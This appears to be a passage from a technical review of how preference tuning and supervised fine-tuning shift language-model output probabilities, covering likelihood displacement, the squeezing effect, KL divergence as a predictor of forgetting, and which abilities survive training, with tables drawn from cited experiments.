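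In their simplest experiment, a model answered whether it agreed with a statement, using a single token. They first ran SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on just one prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over the ten runs:

| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | included "Yes" |
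| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | included "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | included "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |

Yuan and colleagues proved that a one-token preferred answer becomes more likely, but their proof assumes that training changes only the output layer. In a full model, training also changes the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the output layer computes the logits. DPO moves the hidden state towards the preferred token's vector in the output layer and away from the rejected token's vector. Another token also becomes more likely if its vector points in the same direction as the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

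For example, suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 0) for "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1). A step in that direction raises the logit for "Yes", leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never", in proportion to 3, 0 and −2. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, as intended, but "Yes" has gained most. This happens because "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which the subtraction mostly removes.

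For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred answer, and $H_l$ is the sum over the rejected one. The score resembles Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between sets. Higher scores were associated with larger falls in the probability of the preferred answers, and on the lowest-scoring pairs those answers became more likely. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict displacement, so shared wording is a poor guide to which pairs cause it.

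In the most worrying result, models refused unsafe requests less often after DPO that was meant to make them refuse more often. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per request from each starting model and labelled refusals as better. If both answers or neither refused, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

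For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, like "No" and "Never". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less. Training a model to prefer one of two good answers can therefore weaken the behaviour they share.

### The squeezing effect

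Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identified another way the preferred answer can lose probability. Pushing down one token raises the logit of each other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. They named this the squeezing effect. In this made-up example, each column shows one step that pushes down a single token.

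| Next token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89% | 74% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Token D had a probability of only 1%, but pushing it down raised A's probability by nine percentage points, nearly all of it taken from B and C. Pushing down A, which was already likely, raised the probability of all the others. The effect is therefore worst when the model would hardly ever write the rejected answer, as often happens with off-policy data. In DPO, the upward push on the preferred token offsets this effect where the two answers first differ, because both pushes apply to the same logits. After that point, the tokens in each answer follow different text, so the two pushes no longer apply to the same logits.

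Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion weights, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. They tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text, all of which fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answers. The log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. In SFT with similar settings, the log-probability of the preferred answer rose more slowly, from −130 to −90. DPO mainly strengthened what the model already favoured, which may explain why some DPO models repeat phrases.

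Like the preference loss, SFT affected more than the answers it trained on. It made the model more likely to answer a given question with the preferred answer to a different training question, which Ren and Sutherland suggest may cause some hallucinations.

A smaller experiment shows that DPO can make an answer outside the training data more likely. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, asked a small Qwen2.5 model for 11 × 12. They trained it with five correct answers as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer.

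*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the push against rejected answers grows fastest. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found the same effect in models that also process images, mainly when it was easy to tell the rejected answer from the preferred one and DPO's weighting did not suppress the rejected answer's gradient.

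If improbable rejected answers cause the problem, making them more probable before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers, then ordinary DPO. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model beat the standard one in 65–69% of comparisons after two to six epochs of DPO, although it had been slightly worse before DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 52–60%.

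Sampling both answers from the model also makes the rejected answer more probable, which should reduce squeezing. But it can make the two answers more alike, which increases the displacement that Razin and colleagues describe. Their refusal data came from the starting models and still caused a severe failure. DPO on a separate set of answers from many models did not cause such a failure.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that lowering the probability of rejected answers may also help DPO generalise better than SFT, by limiting the increase in the probability of preferred answers early in training and guiding the model later.

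RLHF partly guards against moving probability to bad answers. If a bad answer becomes more likely during training, the model will start to write it, and the reward model can give it a low score. Offline DPO lacks this safeguard because it never samples new answers.

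## How far the model's outputs move

A falling DPO loss doesn't show how far a model's output probabilities have moved overall, so researchers measure that separately, usually with KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues took the fullest measurements, mostly with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the same gain on a new task, reinforcement learning moved a model's outputs less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did, and the model forgot less. But when they tried a preference loss on fixed data, the results resembled SFT's. Training on the model's own current answers appears to matter more than training on preferences.

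### Comparing the methods at equal success

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small chat model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-arm control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning on the language models, they used GRPO with a reward only for success and no KL penalty.

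Stronger models supplied the SFT answers for two of the language tasks. DeepSeek R1 wrote up to 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the researchers kept one with the correct final answer, which gave them examples for 96% of the problems. They collected the chemistry answers from GPT-4o in the same way.

The language models were tested for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. The robot model was tested on opening and closing drawers.

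The comparison includes only the best of the dozens of models trained with each method, because a badly tuned run can make any method appear to cause forgetting. For the language models, the supervised fine-tuning runs used five learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, four batch sizes, and one or two passes over the data. The reinforcement learning runs used five learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

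As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities while accuracy on the new task was modest, then lost them quickly as it rose. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights.

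The sweep's smallest SFT learning rate for language models was twice the peak rate that Tülu 3 used for SFT on a larger model, so the results don't show how much the models would have forgotten at a lower rate.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measure of change that would predict forgetting whichever method they used. This required many more runs than they could do with language models, so they built a toy task from images. They trained a small network on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. To mimic a question with several good answers, they counted any label of the right parity as correct for a digit, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

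The table shows how well a curve fitted to each measure predicted forgetting. An R² of 1 would mean the measure accounted for all the variation between models.

| Measure of change | R² in the toy task |
|---|---|
| KL, starting model first | 0.96 |
| KL, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
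| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted length of the update | 0.58 |
| Weights, largest singular value of the update | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, two measures of distance | 0.52 and 0.55 |

The share of unchanged weights did not work as a predictor, because the sparsity disappeared in 32-bit training. In the language models, KL divergence with the starting model as the first argument had an R² of 0.71. Lambert quotes an R² of 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the toy task, which makes the relationship look tighter than it is in language models.

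KL and forgetting both tend to grow during training, so we would expect some correlation between them. But weights also move further during training, and the distance they moved predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. A comparison of two versions of SFT provides better evidence. In one, the network learned to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In the other, the training labels varied between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. The two versions had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but at the same KL they forgot the same amount.

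The KL is measured on the new task, so it is odd that a shift in how the network labels digits predicts how badly it will do on clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain this, but they found that the training steps with the largest KL shifts on digits also pointed more in the direction that raises the loss on clothing.

### Why training on current answers stays close

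Suppose a model answers a certain question wrongly 60% of the time. It gives one right answer 30% of the time and another, rarer right answer 10% of the time. Training could make the model always right in several ways:

| Trained model | Wrong | Common right answer | Rare right answer | KL, trained model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only right answers, in the old proportions | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
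| Always gives the common right answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Imitates a teacher who always gives the rare one | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

All three models score 100%, but they differ a lot in how far they have moved. To see why the first is closest, let $p$ be the starting model, $S$ the set of right answers, and $q$ any model that is always right. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

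where $p(\cdot \mid S)$ is the starting model's distribution over right answers alone, here 75% and 25%. The last term is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, and every model that is always right has to pay it. The first term is an extra cost for changing the proportions among the right answers. It is zero for the first model and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for the third.

Sampling answers from a model and discarding the wrong ones produces exactly this closest distribution. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 repeats a similar process with each new batch of answers. An SFT teacher's answers need not occur in the same proportions as the model's, and the teacher may consistently give an answer that the model rarely gives.

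The convergence theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues builds on this argument. It assumes that the network fits the filtered answers almost perfectly in each round, and that the distributions the network can represent form a well-behaved mathematical family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the second condition.

The first condition also matters, because real training takes only a small step before sampling again. Suppose training in the example adjusts the three logits directly by the expected gradient of the reward. The logit of the common right answer at first rises three times as fast as that of the rare one, because the model writes the common answer three times as often. By the time 99% of the answers are right, the model gives the common answer about 95% of the time and the rare one about 4%. Its KL from the start is about 1.02, compared with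 0.86 for a model that reached the same success rate by reweighting. In this example, reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the starting model, but not as close as it could for that success rate.

### The two directions of KL

The theorem is about KL with the trained model first, but the best predictor of forgetting was KL with the starting model first. In the toy task this mismatch hardly matters, because the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of a method in which a model acts as its own teacher, contains a formula that narrows the gap further. If the starting model is right with probability $z$ and the trained model with probability $\alpha$, then

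$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = z\ln\frac{z}{\alpha} + (1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha} + z\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^+\,\|\,\pi^+) + (1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^-\,\|\,\pi^-)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. Plus and minus signs mark each model's distributions over right and wrong answers, respectively. The first two terms depend only on the success rates. The other two are zero when the trained model keeps the starting model's proportions among right answers and among wrong answers. So at a given success rate, reweighting the starting model is the smallest change in this direction too.

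With the starting model first, the KL in the example is 2.09 for a reweighted model that is right 99% of the time, and 3.25 for a model that gives the rare answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. As success approaches 100%, the second term grows without limit, because the model rarely gives wrong answers that it used to give often. Higher success alone can therefore increase the KL in this direction, so comparisons need to match success on the new task.

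### The test with a preference loss

As described earlier, Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods to separate the effect of whose answers a model trains on from the effect of making wrong answers less likely. One was SimPO, a preference loss, so this test on the chemistry questions is their most direct evidence about preference tuning.

| Method | Source of right answers | Wrong answers pushed down | KL at the same accuracy |
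|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Its own | Smaller |
| "1–0 Reinforce" | The current model | None | Smaller |
| SFT | GPT-4o | None | Larger |
| SimPO | GPT-4o | An external model's | Larger |

"1–0 Reinforce" amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled throughout training. It moved the outputs about as far as GRPO did, and the model forgot about as much. SimPO learns from comparisons, but it used the same preferred answers as SFT and behaved like SFT. It moved the outputs no less than SFT did, which suggests that learning from comparisons doesn't keep a model close to its starting point.

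This is good evidence against the idea that a preference loss inherently keeps changes to a model small. It is weaker evidence about the preference stage of a typical chat model, because SimPO ran at the same learning rates as SFT. Those rates were 20 to 180 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Tülu 3 used for DPO on a larger model. The paper's version of SimPO also compares the total log-probabilities of the two answers, whereas the original SimPO averages them over tokens. The test used only one small model and one task.

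The result doesn't contradict the low KL that Meng and colleagues measured for SimPO. They used a small learning rate and answers sampled from their starting model, and either choice could have kept the outputs close to that model's.

The test included neither DPO nor RLHF with a reward model. RLHF samples from the current model, as GRPO does, so with similar settings it would probably stay closer to the starting model than SFT on outside answers does. Offline DPO on another model's answers is more like the SimPO run. DPO's reference model changes how strongly each pair counts, but it doesn't make the training answers any more likely under the starting model.

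### How fresh the answers must be

In the four-way test, the on-policy answers were written by the model itself and kept up to date as it trained. *Retaining by Doing* separated these properties by running SFT on correct answers that the model had written once, before training began. Across Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion weights, this SFT caused considerably more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass over the data reduced the forgetting substantially. To limit forgetting, the answers therefore need to come from something close to the current model.

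These SFT results suggest that DPO may move a model further from its starting point when developers sample the preference pairs only once, before training, than when they use fresh pairs sampled during training. *Retaining by Doing* tested only checkable rewards and SFT, so its results can't show how large the difference is for a preference loss.

### When SFT beats reinforcement learning

If KL explains forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its examples keep the model close to its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the toy task, where they could calculate an ideal set of training labels. For each image, they took the starting network's probabilities, dropped the labels with the wrong parity and rescaled the rest. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution reached high accuracy with less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

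The small-step calculation above suggests why SFT could do better. Reinforcement learning tends to make an already common right answer even more common, while the ideal labels keep the right answers in their old proportions. In another toy experiment, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning produced the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as that network had. Both results support the view that the distribution a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

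But the success of the ideal labels is hard to reconcile with *Retaining by Doing*. Correct answers sampled once from a starting language model follow the same ideal distribution, yet SFT on them caused a lot of forgetting. Sample size may explain the difference. The toy network chooses among ten labels and sees many similar images, so it can learn the right proportions. A written solution is one draw from an enormous number of possible texts, and repeated training on it makes that text more likely at the expense of the others. Fresh sampling replaces the examples before the model can fit them too closely. The default SFT learning rate in *Retaining by Doing* was also high, at 1 × 10⁻⁴, which probably made the forgetting worse.

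### Mixed results in other experiments

Reinforcement learning also moved outputs less than SFT in at least one other setting. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights and measured its KL from the starting model on the training data. When the methods reached their best performance, after about 100 steps, SFT had moved the outputs furthest and GRPO had stayed close to the starting model. The comparison wasn't fully matched, because SFT used 100,000 problems with one solution each and GRPO used 10,000 problems with eight attempts each.

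In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) present the main challenge to KL as a predictor of forgetting. They taught chat models new facts from two sets of documents, one of invented news and one of biomedical text, using several kinds of fine-tuning and distillation. They then compared each model's KL per token on the training text with how much worse it had become at following instructions and solving mathematics problems.

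| Model | Documents | Correlation with forgetting, instructions | Correlation with forgetting, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

In three of the eight cases, models that had moved further forgot less. However, Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that each correlation rests on only six models. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. Forgetting was also milder on the biomedical documents, so there was less of it for KL to predict. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on them left the Llama model's instruction-following score unchanged at 85.3%. The rule may not hold for every kind of training, but these results are too few to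 overturn it.

In the same experiments, adding a KL penalty to SFT reduced forgetting in some cases and not in others. For the Qwen model trained on news, the instruction-following score fell from 80.7% to 65.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.8% with the penalty. Training the model on its own rephrasings of the news gave 63.9%, slightly worse than using the original text. The rephrasings have the model's wording, but their facts are still new to it, so it would have been unlikely to write them without the document. They are therefore not on-policy in the sense that matters here.

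### The target also matters

People often explain the difference between the methods by the direction of the KL divergence each one minimises. SFT minimises forward KL, so the model has to spread probability over everything in the data, whereas reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which lets the model settle on a few good answers. One might therefore expect SFT to preserve more old behaviour.

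*Retaining by Doing* tested this with simple bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. When the model could form only one peak, SFT did preserve slightly more, losing 64% of its overlap with the old behaviour compared with 70% for reinforcement learning. When the model had two peaks, SFT lost 12%, while reinforcement learning left the old peak largely intact. The direction of KL alone therefore doesn't determine which method preserves more of the old behaviour.

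Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, developed the two-peak picture into a set of theorems. Suppose a model behaves in its old way with probability $w$ and in the new way with probability $1-w$, and the two kinds of behaviour don't overlap. If SFT uses only examples of the new behaviour, its loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\ln(1-w) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}})$$

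where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the data and $q_{\text{new}}$ is the model's version of the new behaviour. The first term is 0.69 when $w$ is 50%, 0.11 when it is 10%, and zero when the old behaviour has gone. Training therefore removes the old behaviour even if the model has already learned the new one perfectly. If a fifth of the examples show the old behaviour, the best value of $w$ is 20%.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan assume that the reinforcement learning target already contains the old behaviour, and they prove that training keeps it. So the two methods differ in their targets as well as in the direction of KL. The paper's formulas show that SFT on a suitable mixture also keeps the old behaviour. The paper also analyses a reinforcement learning method that can lose the old behaviour when the penalty for leaving the starting model is too weak.

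In preference tuning, $\beta$ and the rewards determine how much of the reference model's behaviour the RLHF target keeps. The theory is a rough guide at best, because it assumes that any probability new behaviour gains comes from old behaviour. A real model's answers depend on the prompt, so learning chemistry needn't take any probability away from its answers about history.

### What is known about DPO

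There seems to be no published measurement of KL for DPO and SFT trained on the same data. The closest is the comparison of SimPO with SFT, in which both methods were trained on the same preferred answers. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO changed a model's abilities and behaviour less than SFT on instructions did, but it did not measure KL.

We can't work out from theory how far DPO moves a model's outputs, because the DPO loss doesn't determine the final probabilities. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers and one training pair. The DPO loss is zero for a model that gives the preferred answer 20% of the time, the third answer 80% of the time, and the rejected answer never. The SFT loss on the preferred answer is zero only if the model always gives that answer.

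On the earlier question, with the common right answer preferred over the wrong one, those probabilities would put the model at a KL of 1.58 from its start. The reweighted model has a KL of 0.92 and also has a DPO loss of zero. The network, the learning rate and when training stops determine which of these a real DPO run approaches. A useful experiment would therefore train DPO and SFT on the same preferred answers at several learning rates, then compare KL in both directions among models that had improved equally.

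## Which abilities are kept

A shift in a model's output probabilities matters most when the model gets worse at something. Preference tuning can make a model lose abilities, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually causes more loss in direct comparisons. Recent experiments suggest that much of the loss from SFT comes from aggressive training settings. Researchers do not seem to have published a comparison of SFT and DPO in which they tuned both methods to keep old abilities.

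### The drop after RLHF in 2022

OpenAI reported an early case of lost abilities in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues. People preferred the RLHF models' answers to those of GPT-3, the base model, but the RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French to English. The paper called this loss an "alignment tax".

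A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward, and scores on two reading tests still never fully recovered. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage worked better, though some gaps remained. This added an imitation loss to preference tuning, so imitation can also protect abilities when its data covers them.

### Gains and losses by stage in Olmo 3

Newer open models have scores for each training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports them for "Instruct" models, which answer directly, and "Think" models, which write out long reasoning before answering. This table compares each model's scores before and after DPO.

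| Model | Tests that rose | Tests that fell | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, 7B | 18 | 2 | Programming, 1.2 points |
| Instruct, 32B | 18 | 2 | Safety, 3.2 points |
| Think, 7B | 11 | 6 | Mathematics and exact instructions, 2.0 points each |
| Think, 32B | 14 | 3 | Exact instructions, 3.3 points |

The 7B Instruct model made some large gains, rising from 65.1% to 79.6% on the MATH competition problems and from 51.0% to 69.3% on a collection of reasoning tasks. Some of the falls were too small to distinguish from noise. The Think models lost 0.1 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which repeated runs typically differ by about 0.2.

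These results don't include the base model's scores on the same tests, so they can't show how much ability was lost during SFT. They may also overstate how well DPO preserves abilities, because the developers tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, then used these same tests to choose among the resulting models. Abilities that the tests don't measure may have declined more.

A lower score on a knowledge test need not mean that a model has lost knowledge. On PopQA, which asks about often obscure people and things, DPO raised the score by about 4 to 5 points in all four models. The next stage, reinforcement learning with a mixture of checkable rewards and scores from a judge model, lowered it by 1 to 7 points. DPO is unlikely to have taught the models many obscure facts, so each stage more likely changed how readily they stated what they already knew.

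The preference data and the starting model also affect which abilities DPO preserves. When Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model on Tülu 3's preference data, its scores fell on only two of 14 tests, by 1.3 points or less. When they trained it on code preferences alone instead, it gained 13 points on one programming test but lost 7 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It also lost the 10 points on school science questions mentioned earlier. A Qwen model trained on the same code preferences gained 12 points on the programming test, and its HellaSwag and science scores hardly changed.

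### Imitating the preferred answers or comparing them

Ettinger and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO more directly. They took a 7B Think model that had already been through SFT and trained one copy to imitate the preferred answers in their DPO dataset. They trained another copy with DPO to prefer those answers to the rejected ones.

| Test | Before | After more SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
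| Average of ten tests | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

Further SFT on the preferred answers lowered all ten scores, while DPO lowered three and raised seven. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitating the preferred answers made the model worse because they were worse than the examples it had already learned from. DPO could still learn from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, because a much weaker model had written the rejected ones.

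The Olmo 3 comparison is some of the best evidence that preference tuning can keep abilities that SFT on the same preferred answers would damage. It also shows that on-policy data isn't always necessary to keep them, since other models wrote both answers in every pair. Shenfeld and colleagues' SimPO test suggested the opposite, but it used SFT's high learning rates. A lower learning rate might have reduced the damage from SFT in the Olmo 3 comparison.

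### The case for on-policy data

*Retaining by Doing* makes the broadest case that training on a model's own current answers preserves abilities. It compares SFT with GRPO on checkable tasks, so it doesn't test preference tuning. The training tasks were following exact instructions, answering MMLU questions, and solving Countdown puzzles, in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. After training a model on one task, the researchers tested it on the other two, mathematics, and two sets of safety prompts.

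SFT on correct answers from a larger model caused severe forgetting. After SFT on MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points there but lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tests. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points on MMLU and lost nothing on the other tests. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 14.6 points on the other tests with SFT and 0.2 with GRPO.

The researchers then looked for the part of GRPO that prevented forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on exact instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each answer's reward with the group average. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO, but forgot just as little on MMLU and Countdown. Both algorithms train on the model's current answers, so the researchers attributed the low forgetting to that data.

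SFT also made ordinary conversation worse. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers, the Llama model's win rate was 41.6% before training on Countdown, 0.0% after SFT, and 42.0% after GRPO. However, the SFT examples for Countdown contained no reasoning. A model that learned to reply with a bare equation would lose almost any comparison of chat answers, even if training had erased none of its knowledge.

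### Choosing settings for retention

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that such comparisons blame SFT for the effects of badly chosen settings. They first trained Qwen 2.5 7B to choose software tools and fill in their inputs, a task that Shenfeld and colleagues had used to study forgetting. Two SFT runs learned the task almost equally well:

| | Before | Aggressive SFT | Gentler SFT |
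|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | – | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Examples per batch | – | 64 | 16 |
| New task | 41.2% | 67.4% | 66.3% |
| Average of six old tests | 65.0% | 54.3% | 63.5% |

The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the aggressive run but kept 9.27 more points on the old tests. The new-task test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question. A developer who looked only at the new task would choose the aggressive run and lose far more on the old tests than they gained on the new one.

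Joshi and colleagues then repeated four experiments from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell shows the change on the new task, then the average change on the old tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Aggressive SFT | Gentler SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, exact instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
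| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, exact instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

In the first row, SFT matched GRPO with almost no forgetting, although it trained on another model's answers. But GRPO learned more than gentler SFT in the second row, learned more and forgot less in the third, and forgot less in the fourth. The comparison may understate GRPO's performance, because Joshi and colleagues searched for better SFT settings but took GRPO's from the earlier work as best they could establish them.

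The exact settings used in the earlier work are uncertain. *Retaining by Doing* gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for its larger models, but Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the released training script and reproduced the severe forgetting at that higher rate. At the rate stated in the paper, with a smaller batch, the 8B model forgot very little when it learned to follow exact instructions.

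*Retaining by Doing* tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well, even with more passes over the data. Batch size may explain part of the difference. Joshi and colleagues' gentler run on MMLU used batches of 16 instead of the aggressive run's 128, so it took eight times as many steps at a fifth of the learning rate. Its weights could have moved 1.6 times as far as in the aggressive run, by the rough limit used earlier (the learning rate times the number of steps).

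A run that forgets less therefore doesn't have to change the weights less in total. Joshi and colleagues measured the size of the weight changes in three ways, and none of the measures clearly separated the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't.

Most of the loss was in tasks where the model has to write a free-form answer. In the aggressive tool-use run, the instruction-following score fell from 73% to 40%, while the MMLU score fell only from 71.8% to 70.5%. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at producing an answer in the required form.

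### A rule for gain plus retention

To compare methods fairly, Joshi and colleagues choose each method's settings by a single score:

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is the change in accuracy on the new task, and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ is the average change over nine older abilities, which is negative when the model forgets. A run that gains 30 points on the new task and loses an average of 2 on the older abilities scores 28, so it beats one that gains 32 and loses 9, which scores 23. Where there was enough data, the settings were chosen on one set of questions and the results were reported on another.

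Their main comparison was between SFT and self-distillation, not preference tuning. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a worked example and acts as the teacher. The model being trained, the student, answers without the example and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of its own answer. The training text is therefore on-policy, but the method uses no judgements about which answer is better. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B at the settings with the best combined score.

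| New task | SFT: gained, lost | Self-distillation: gained, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6, 1.4 | 37.0, 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5, 2.8 | 28.5, 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3, 9.9 | 26.7, 5.4 |

Self-distillation and SFT were close on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, self-distillation learned more and forgot less. Joshi and colleagues also tried a second rule, which takes the largest gain available within a fixed limit on forgetting. With a limit of 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gained 7.3.

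On-policy training's main remaining advantage was that it was less sensitive to the choice of settings. Self-distillation had a wider range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting, and it forgot less beyond that range. It could still forget badly at settings that gave strong results on the new task, so it needed careful tuning too.

The combined score gives little weight to a large loss in any one ability. Because $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ is an average of nine abilities, losing nine points on one counts the same as losing one point on the new task. At the best SFT settings for the bar exam, the model lost 19 points in mathematics and 23 in following instructions, and its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 21.5% to 10.7%. A developer who cares about safety would need a separate limit on how far the jailbreak score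 may fall.

Joshi and colleagues leave DPO to future work, but their results suggest that the DPO stage of a typical pipeline preserves abilities because its learning rate is low. Tülu 3 8B's learning rate for DPO, for example, was a twentieth of the rate in the gentler tool-use run.

### Forgetting from a teacher's style

SFT may cause forgetting in a way that reinforcement learning doesn't, even when every example is correct. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but a teacher might always write "4". SFT trains the model to copy that wording along with the answer, while a reward for correctness treats all three replies alike. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies the consequences in a simple mathematical model that scores each possible reply and chooses the one with the highest score.

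In this model, a reply's score is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its wording. Suppose that on a question from an earlier task, every correct reply scores 1 and every wrong reply scores 0. If SFT on a new task adds 1.5 to the wording part of one wrong reply's score, that reply now scores higher than the correct ones, and the language model answers incorrectly even though its scores for meaning haven't changed.

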